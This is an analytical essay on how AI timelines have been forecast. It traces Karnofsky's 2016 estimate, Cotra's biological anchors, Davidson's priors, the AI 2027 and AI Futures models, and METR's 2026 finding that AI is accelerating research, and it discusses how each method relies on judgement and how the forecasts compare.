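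Karnofsky had made this criticism himself. In 2012, he rejected an argument he had heard from supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that even an "infinitesimal chance of success" would make the institute the best charity. (Open Philanthropy notes that the institute itself consistently opposed such arguments.) In 2016, he said his own case was different because he had investigated the question from every angle he could find, rather than choosing 10% merely because he couldn't prove that the probability was lower. He added that the investigation could have produced a lower figure and that he expected the result to hold for at least six months.

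He also argued that 10% was large enough for him to tell apart from smaller probabilities, and gave two forecasts for comparison. He saw a 5% or lower chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and gave the same figure for a pill or protein drug that worked extremely well against a broad range of cancers. A note from Open Philanthropy excludes cases where AI is a main cause of either development. Without that exclusion, the three forecasts would be hard to compare, because transformative AI could bring about either development.

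These comparisons show that Karnofsky did not give a 10% chance to every futuristic technology, but it would take a long record of forecasts with known outcomes to show that he could reliably tell a 10% event from a 5% one. The comparisons were also uneven, because the meat and the drug were particular products, while transformative AI was a deliberately broad target. A broader target is more likely to be reached even if progress is no faster.

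Karnofsky accepted that a forecast of such an extreme event needs strong support, but pointed out that the agricultural and industrial revolutions both happened within the past 10,000 years, the second within the past 300. Two revolutions in 10,000 years would imply a chance of about 0.4% in any 20-year period, and one in 300 years would imply between 6% and 7%. Karnofsky did not make these calculations, and the results are too far apart to settle much. But both are below 10%, so his estimate needed the evidence about AI itself.

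Even if the 10% is right, any one grant has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone might object to a grant for that reason, but the same objection applies to many sensible precautions. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a road. Failing to look once adds a risk of very roughly eight in a million, but a lifetime of not looking is plainly dangerous. *Pascal's Wager is defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs* suggests considering the chance that the whole effort succeeds instead of how much each extra dollar adds to that chance.

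Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that safety work would prevent that catastrophe. Safety work then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting disaster, which is small but within the range of risks people insure against. Karnofsky's timing estimate supplies only the first of these three numbers. In the companion essay, he said that catastrophic accidents with AI did not seem very likely overall, and that the people he consulted disagreed greatly about the risk. His answer to the charge of Pascal's Mugging is therefore good on timing but incomplete on the other two probabilities.

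### The cost of giving only a lower bound

Karnofsky's "at least 10%" could mean 10%, 30% or 60%. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained about this in 2021, in the online discussion of Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He wrote that a lower bound is easier to defend and was enough to justify the funder's plans, but that readers never learn the real estimate and tend to remember the lowest reasonable figure. He saw the same habit elsewhere in effective altruism and blamed it partly on a fear of sounding alarmist. Each writer's caution might be sensible, but together the writers would lead readers to underestimate how worried informed people were.

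This complaint fits the essay. Even Karnofsky's "best-guess probability" was given only as 10% or more. Other documents hint at the upper end. The companion essay says that transformative AI might quite plausibly be more than 100 years away. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which announced a $30 million grant, describes arrival within 20 years as "sooner than expected". That suggests the funder thought arrival by then was less likely than not, but its probability could still have been anywhere from 10% to nearly 50%.

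A lower bound was enough for the decision Karnofsky faced in 2016, because if a 10% chance justified making AI risk a priority, a 40% chance would have justified it even more. A lower bound is much less useful for choosing between slow and fast projects. A 20-year project that AI would make useless keeps up to 90% of its expected value if the chance of AI arriving in that time is 10%, but only up to 60% if the chance is 40%. A reader who took 10% as the funder's actual estimate could therefore have greatly overvalued slow projects. Because the essay didn't give that estimate, it was also easier for people to dispute in 2025 what the funder had believed.

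Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, was replying about the draft report's own estimate of a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith distinguished between deciding what deserves attention, where it is cautious to emphasise the higher estimates, and saying what one actually believes. Carlsmith warned that people can exaggerate to be cautious as well as understate to seem respectable, and gave a range of 0.1% to 40% alongside the best guess. If Karnofsky had done the same in 2016, readers would have known both what he believed and how unsure he was.

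### What an outsider could check

Karnofsky did not expect the essay to convince many people, and he went through the argument saying which parts a reader could verify.

| Part of the argument | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Surveys and trends | A search of the published evidence |
| Recent progress in deep learning | Technical knowledge, or an adviser who has it |
| The possibility that a few general discoveries would be enough | Deep expertise, or conversations with experts in several subjects |
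| The core open problems and what they imply about timing | Trusted advisers of their own, or becoming a technical expert |

Karnofsky's main justification for his view was his advisers' judgements, and readers had to take his word for them. Anyone could look up the surveys, but he said that surveys and trends would not justify his view by themselves.

They also had to share his trust in the advisers. He was relying on them to reason well about what would be difficult for AI, to hear about important work elsewhere and to report accurately what other researchers believed. A reader could tell from the advisers' publications whether they were good researchers, but not whether they were good at judging how long a problem would take to solve.

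Open Philanthropy did sometimes publish accounts of its conversations. Its *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) summarises one from its investigation of AI risk. The key points concern the effects of faster AI progress and of new funding, and none gives a date. For the 2016 estimate, the funder could have asked the six participants for permission to publish their separate probabilities anonymously. Readers still couldn't have judged whether the reasoning was sound, but they would have seen whether all six said about 10% or one person's high figure had raised the overall estimate.

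Personal ties made it harder to take the advice on trust. By March 2017, Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, and Christiano had also become a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. On its grant page, the funder disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that it had consulted its technical advisers about the grant. None of this shows that the timing estimate was wrong, and the disclosure let readers take the ties into account. In August 2017, however, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations, which left outsiders with less information about such ties.

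### From the estimate to the priority

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by how important they were, how neglected they were, and how much progress more work could bring. The timing estimate affected how it judged importance and potential progress.

On importance, Karnofsky argued that the stakes were so much higher than in any American policy issue the funder had explored that they outweighed a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". If two problems are equally neglected and equally easy to work on, one with a 10% chance of arising must matter more than ten times as much as one that is certain to rank higher in expected value. He believed AI passed this test, but he didn't put numbers on the stakes.

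The estimate also weakened his earlier view that technical safety work would probably be irrelevant by the time transformative AI arrived, because AI methods would have changed so much. That is less likely if transformative AI arrives within 20 years. Conversations about particular technical problems persuaded him that there was useful work to do whenever it arrived.

He chose 20 years because he considered that timeframe urgent for a philanthropist. Foundations often do the most good by helping fields and institutions grow, which can take decades. If the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years had been negligible, AI would have stayed a focus area but ranked lower.

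The ranking also depended on how AI compared with other potentially transformative developments, such as much better control over human biology, very cheap clean energy and radically improved manufacturing. Karnofsky doubted that most of these were much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years. The main exception was a pandemic, which the funder already worked on. But he admitted that he had not investigated many of them to his satisfaction. The AI forecast had taken much of a year, far longer than the others.

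In 2016, the priority mainly meant more time from senior staff, which was scarcer than money, and the funder planned a formal review after about a year. The decision would therefore be fairly easy to reverse if the estimate turned out to be wrong. The commitments grew in 2017. Dewey said that a major test of the programme's work was now whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning for the OpenAI grant, which paid $10 million a year for three years and gave Karnofsky a seat on the board. It argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, the cause would be disproportionately important and OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily influential.

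Planning around an unlikely early date can make sense if grants do much more good when AI arrives early. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, that scenario accounts for most of a grant's expected value only if the grant would do more than nine times as much good in it as it would otherwise. If the chance is 1%, the grant would have to do more than 99 times as much good. Karnofsky thought that a 10% chance justified a high priority and that a negligible chance would not. He didn't say what he would have done at 1%, the only figure in which he was highly confident.

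## How do model-based estimates work, and where does judgement enter?

Karnofsky's 10% depended on the judgement of a few advisers. By early 2019, Open Philanthropy was deciding where to expand its giving and wanted to defer less. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, set out to write a fairly simple evaluation of the advisers' arguments, but complications kept coming up, as she recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The project grew into the biological anchors model of 2020.

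The model compares the computation needed to train a transformative system with the computation that the biggest developer could afford. Transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when

budget × computation per dollar ≥ computation needed with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in methods since 2020

Computation here means a number of FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication.

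### How much computation would it take?

Nobody has trained a transformative system, so Cotra used the development of human intelligence as a guide to how much computation training one might take. The simplest starting point is a single human life. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Cotra raised this figure to a median of about 10²⁸ because she expected a machine to learn much less efficiently than a child. At the other extreme, she estimated that animal brains have performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total since the first neurons evolved.

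Three anchors in between got most of the weight. They assume a neural network roughly comparable to the brain and use experience with smaller networks to estimate the computation needed to train it, which is F × H × N. F is the number of operations the network performs per second of thinking, N is the number of examples it must learn from, and H is the seconds of thinking it needs to get feedback on one example. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while someone learning to run a research project may wait months. With F = 10¹⁶, N = 10¹⁵ and H = 3,000 seconds (50 minutes), training takes 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

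| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning takes as much computation as a human childhood and youth, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, feedback after decades | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
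| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The highest median is 10 trillion times the lowest. Cotra could not have measured how much confidence to place in each one, so the weights are her opinion.

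### One path through the model

The calculation for one anchor is short. The inputs below are close to Cotra's, with abrupt limits where she used smooth curves.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed with 2020 methods | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP (medium horizon) | Judgement |
| Better algorithms | Halve the need every 2 years, up to a thousandfold | Judgement, informed by measurements on narrow tasks |
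| Computation per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ FLOP | Rough measurement |
| Cheaper hardware | Doubles computation per dollar every 2.5 years | Judgement about whether a past trend continues |
| Largest training budget | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years | Judgement |
| Limit on the budget | 1% of American GDP | Judgement |
| American GDP | $21 trillion in 2020, growing 3% a year | Measured start, judged growth |

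Even the inputs with data behind them required judgement. Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed longer halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable |
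|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 1.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ |

The affordable amount of computation reaches the needed amount around 2044. If the starting need were ten times lower, this would happen in about 2039, and if it were ten times higher, in about 2051. The higher need shifts the date more because budgets, hardware and algorithms all improve quickly at first, closing a tenfold gap in about two and a half years. After budgets and algorithms reach their limits, only cheaper hardware and economic growth continue to narrow the gap, and closing a tenfold gap takes seven and a half years. A 2025 budget of $10 billion would not change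 the 2044 date, because spending would still reach its limit of 1% of GDP before then.

Cotra did this for a wide range of values under each anchor. For each year, she multiplied the chance that training would be affordable under each anchor by that anchor's weight, then added the results. To use invented figures, if the chances for 2040 were 95% under the lifetime anchor, 70% for short horizon, 45% for genome, 30% for medium horizon, 5% for long horizon and zero for evolution, the overall chance would be 33%. Cotra's own curve reached 50% near 2050, and she thought that more aggressive inputs could plausibly put the median at 2040, and more conservative ones at 2090.

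### From 2050 to 2030

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She was partly responding to evidence that deep learning had kept improving as developers scaled it up. She had also lowered her bar for what counted as transformative to AI that could take over AI research, and thought it more plausible that training with quick feedback would be enough.

Kokotajlo went further with the same spreadsheet. He recalls changing each input to what he believed and getting a median of about 2030. He disagreed with Cotra mainly about the computation needed, because he thought she had put far too much probability on enormous amounts. Two changes to the simple path would move it just as far.

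| Version of the path | Date |
|---|---|
| Medium horizon, as above | 2044 |
| Medium horizon, but algorithms halve the need every year without limit | 2036 |
| Short horizon, with Cotra's slower algorithmic progress for that anchor (halving every 3 years) | 2035 |
| Short horizon, and algorithms halve the need every year without limit | 2030 |

Neither change was outlandish in 2020. A halving time of one year is only a little shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had measured, and Cotra had already given the short-horizon anchor a fifth of the total weight.

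Yudkowsky thinks this flexibility discredits biological anchoring. In 2025 he asked Kokotajlo why, if the method can produce a forecast of 2030 as easily as 2050, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had shifted his own intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

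Yudkowsky is right that the model's output is not independent evidence for a date. But a model gives people who disagree something specific to argue about, which dates alone do not. If one person forecasts 2030 and another 2050, they can compare spreadsheets, find the row where they differ, and look for data on it. Kokotajlo once argued that everyone should start from some variation of Cotra's model and adjust it, rather than average its date with dates from other methods. This is good advice for anyone who accepts the model's structure, which Yudkowsky does not.

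### The case against biological comparisons

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argued that forecasters can learn almost nothing about AI from the brain's use of computation, because brains and AI work so differently. He pointed to a failed forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with brains and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky also argued that the discovery of a new method could change the computation needed by an unpredictable amount, which a model with a steady halving time can't represent. And he distrusted the resulting forecast because forecasters in many different years had put human-level AI about thirty years away.

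Karnofsky replied that the model did not require AI to resemble the brain. Developers who found no better method could still train ever larger networks, and the model estimated when they could afford the computing power to reach transformative AI this way. A better method would only make it arrive sooner. On this reading, the model is more useful for estimating how late transformative AI is likely to be than for estimating its most likely date. Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute on his blog in 2022 and, in the title, called the model's approach a trick that "might or might not work".

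Karnofsky's reply supports part of the model if one of the anchors is enough. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" allows for the possibility that it isn't. But a funder deciding whether to start a slow project mainly needs the probability of early arrival, which is where an unforeseen shortcut would make the model most wrong. Someone who read the 2050 median as a best guess, a natural reading given its place in a probability distribution, would have been relying on the part of the model that Karnofsky's defence supports least.

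### A forecast without any detail about AI

Davidson's semi-informative priors avoid the brain altogether. Davidson treated each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI and didn't. Before the first trial, the forecaster chooses a probability that it will succeed, written here as 1/a. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (a + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

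m / (a + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central choice was a = 300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 was 16 / 379, or 4%. With a = 100 it would have been 9%, and with a = 1,000 it would have been 1.5%. Davidson based the range on the record of other ambitious technologies, and had to judge which were similar enough to AGI.

Treating each year as one trial ignores the field's growth. Davidson therefore also defined trials by research effort or by computing power, so that a year with more of either contains more trials. Combining these versions raised the central estimate to about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

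In the simple version, another six years without AGI lower the forecast for each future year, regardless of what AI has learned to do in that time. From the start of 2027, the model gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Such a model made sense as a starting point in 2021, but it is a poor summary of the evidence in late 2026.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a steady rate until they approach a limit. But if AI does part of the research, progress should speed up before AI can do all of it. Davidson included this speedup in a compute-centric model in 2023. Open Philanthropy describes the model as estimating how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

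In a simplified model, AI does a fraction f of researchers' tasks without taking any of their time, and researchers put all their time into the rest. They then finish the whole job 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. Automating 20% of tasks makes them 1.25 times as fast, 50% makes them twice as fast, and 95% makes them 20 times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes when the last tasks are automated. Experiments also need computing power, which doesn't grow just because researchers work faster, so overall progress speeds up by less than these figures.

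How much less is a judgement, and it has since become one of the most important inputs in the field.

### titotal and the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario published with several supporting models, one of which forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder. According to its *Takeoff Forecast*, a company with such a system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. The authors' single most likely year was 2027, and their medians were somewhat later.

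The simplest version of the model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. In many of the model's simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In a long critique in June 2025, titotal attacked this assumption. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 6 / 0.1 = 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years, wherever it starts.

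Suppose AI needs ten more doublings to become a superhuman coder. On the accelerating trend, that takes 39 months. If AI were 64 times less capable, it would need 16 doublings, which would take 49 months. The six extra doublings add only ten months, whereas on a steady trend they would add 36. The measured abilities of present AI, supposedly the model's main evidence, therefore have little influence on the forecast. titotal also showed that the curve fitted METR's earlier data badly, and that a graph the authors had shared did not match the curve in their simulations.

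Lifland, who led this part of the work, accepted that the graph was misleading and corrected several errors. But the authors kept the accelerating trend. They argued that an AI that can manage a year-long project may need few new skills for a two-year one, so the later doublings could be easier. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't support the specific figure of 10%.

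The authors also used judgement to adjust their model's output. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he had allowed for mistakes he couldn't identify. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that the later date now looks better to him.

### The Automated Coder and the time horizon

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the dates moved largely because the new model assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. titotal had also questioned the old model's assumption about this speedup.

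The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model projects effective compute (computing power and algorithms combined) and estimates how much an Automated Coder would need. As AI approaches that level, it does more of the coding, which speeds up experiments, so algorithms improve faster. AI also gradually acquires research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments.

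Research taste is hard to measure beyond the human range. Before August 2026, Lifland's median assumption was that a top researcher's taste is worth 3.7 times that of a median one. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median and the pattern continues, the taste of an AI at nine standard deviations, a level no known researcher has reached, would be worth 3.7³, or about 51 times the median. Lifland then raised the multiplier to 4, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation, which increases the estimate for the AI from 51 to 64 times the median.

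The model originally used METR's time horizon to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The horizon had been growing faster over time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons. METR had updated its measurements, and results had come in for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Partly because of this evidence, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

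The effect of each change is easy to see with a starting horizon of 1.5 hours, a working year of 2,000 hours and a constant doubling time.

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 66 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 48 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 42 months |

The faster trend, based mostly on data, makes the forecast date 18 months earlier. The lower requirement, based on an impression, makes it another six months earlier. In the full model, which includes other effects, Kokotajlo's date moved by only about 18 months in total.

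METR's tasks may also be easier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of the time horizon with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had observed on its own research tasks and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach a given horizon on real work only about 20 months later. But Naam also found that the gap was growing, which would mean that the doubling time for real work is longer and the delay could be much greater.

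### Adding uplift and revenue

By August, Lifland and colleagues themselves thought the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast, so they added two other ways of estimating the date. Nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate.

The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If the present uplift is u, the uplift of an Automated Coder is U and the doubling time is d, the wait is

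d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting uplift of u = 2, a target uplift of U = 20, and a doubling time of d = 5 months for the extra uplift (uplift minus 1). The extra uplift has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives quite different dates.

| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
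| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters most, and it is the only input that someone could in principle measure today. Anthropic's staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might stop them from using it. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between these sources and a colleague's private estimate.

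Kokotajlo's doubling time is also a compromise. The Anthropic surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to roughly three and a half months because one of the models was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to two other researchers who thought growth was slower, so this number in the model was partly an average of expert opinions.

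The revenue method fits a curve to the leading AI company's annual revenue. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The authors extended the curve and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. They expected Anthropic's tenfold annual growth to slow, and used a median of five to seven times a year for current growth.

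Each author weighted the three methods. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for each, and the authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement between his three results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three forecasters would be.

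Judgement entered again after the calculation. Brendan Halstead's version put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Overall, the August dates were only slightly earlier than those in April. The authors also stated that their forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They had left this assumption unstated in some earlier forecasts.

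### What changed in November

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which used the company's own index of benchmark scores. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it had risen by about 29 points a year. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

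Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Under their August model, such a figure was very unlikely for November 2026, with less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version, the fastest. It now looked wrong to assume that AI would speed up research only modestly before it automated coding, the assumption that in December 2025 had delayed the forecast dates by several years.

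The authors tried several methods to forecast a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. It arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
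| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| August model, keeping only simulations with an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

In August, Kokotajlo gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

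The February 2027 date deserves particular caution. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the few simulations that match it may be right, or the model may be wrong. Filtering the simulations deals only with the first possibility. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in the model's structure and thinks the event would have had a 30% chance if the structure were wrong. Once the event happens, that confidence should fall to about 55% (0.036 / (0.036 + 0.03)). The authors looked for mistakes in the model but reached no strong conclusions, and they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

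The new data are real, and in April Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rather than to AI doing research. The step from faster scores to an AI-driven 1.7 depends on METR's guess of 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, much as Karnofsky's readers had to trust his advisers in 2016.

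If the acceleration is 1.9 times but AI accounts for only 40% of the extra speed, AI alone produces an acceleration of about 1.4 times. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues for something like this. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model of research progress, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI.

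Tadepalli also doubts the size of the reported speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep current AI instead of an older model, and the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, and roughly 1.1 times for overall progress. The two companies may differ, and 1.3 is probably too low because OpenAI's question compared current AI with an older model rather than with no AI. Still, asking people what they would give up measures the speed-up better than asking them for a multiple.

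Cotra, whose 2020 model had a median near 2050, was among those who found METR's evidence alarming. She now works at METR but was not involved in the investigation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and suspects that many people were making up for having failed to update earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. If Mowshowitz is right, part of the November shift came from forecasters belatedly accepting old evidence, so the size of the shift is a poor measure of how much AI had changed since August.

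Tadepalli's other objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. People who forecast later dates often think this step will be slow, because AI would have to gather data in fields where experiments take months and success is hard to judge. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so a forecaster who expects the later step to take ten years can accept every figure in METR's report without changing that estimate.

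## How have funders weighed models against expert judgement?

Open Philanthropy built its models partly to rely less on the unrecorded conversations behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the date of transformative AI had seemed about the most urgent factual question affecting where the funder would give its money.

Open Philanthropy also wanted models because it had trouble getting useful criticism. In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky recalls that he and some colleagues suspected AI might make this the most important century in history, and wanted to find the flaw in that idea before acting on it too much. They talked to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state their own arguments precisely and hadn't checked many of the facts. The people they consulted had no clear case to refute until Open Philanthropy wrote its models down.

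### How outside experts checked the models

Open Philanthropy asked specialists to review most of its reports.

| Report | Outside check |
|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Machine learning researchers |
| Computing power of the human brain | Neuroscientists, with notes published from over 20 expert conversations |
| Whether AI could cause explosive economic growth | Economists |
| Semi-informative priors | Academics who study uncertainty and probability |
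| Projection of long-run economic growth | No separate review, but the explosive growth report used much of its analysis |
| History of past AI forecasts | None |

Davidson's report on explosive growth links to the economists' reviews, including exchanges with sceptical reviewers. Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but said their disagreements did not seem to show that any report contradicted a clear expert consensus. That standard is easy to meet in a subject where, as he also said, hardly any consensus exists. Economists can judge whether a growth model is reasonable, but no discipline studies how much weight each of Cotra's biological anchors should get.

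The reports were also slow to produce, generally taking more than a year, including a long final stage of expert review, according to participants in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. By December 2021, Davidson had a spreadsheet of the basic compute-centric model, which implied significantly earlier dates than Cotra's. He then spent about a year adding features and responding to feedback, and the report came out two months after ChatGPT. Anyone who relied on the funder's published models in 2022 therefore missed evidence for earlier dates that its staff already had.

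### Karnofsky's combined estimate

In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. By then he defined it more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He listed three sources that gave probabilities.

| Source, as Karnofsky summarised it | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
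| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | More than 10% | About 50% | About 67% |

The survey figures are for high-level machine intelligence. He mentioned that a different wording of the question had produced much later dates, but left those dates out of the table.

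Karnofsky used the semi-informative priors mainly to decide how strong the evidence for an early date had to be. Other arguments served the same purpose, including a projection from economic history which implied that growth would become explosive (over 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065. The projection weakens the objection that a transformation this century is too extraordinary to take seriously, though it doesn't show that AI will cause such growth.

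He never stated how much weight he gave each source. A plain average of the three figures for 2100 is 57%, well below his 67%. If he weighted the survey and the biological anchors equally, his 67% implies a weight of only about 15% for the semi-informative priors, and his 2060 figure implies even less.

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, an outside critique, found his numbers consistent with his sources but asked him to explain the weights. It also noted that six of the nine pieces he linked to were Open Philanthropy analyses. Cotra's best guess for 2036 was 18%, but she thought anything from about 2% to 45% could be defensible. The critics fitted curves to the 2036 and 2100 figures alone, which gave 11% to 42% by 2060, below Karnofsky's 50%. These curves may be too low for 2060, since they gave 41% or 42% for the survey, while the critics' own reading of the survey was 49%.

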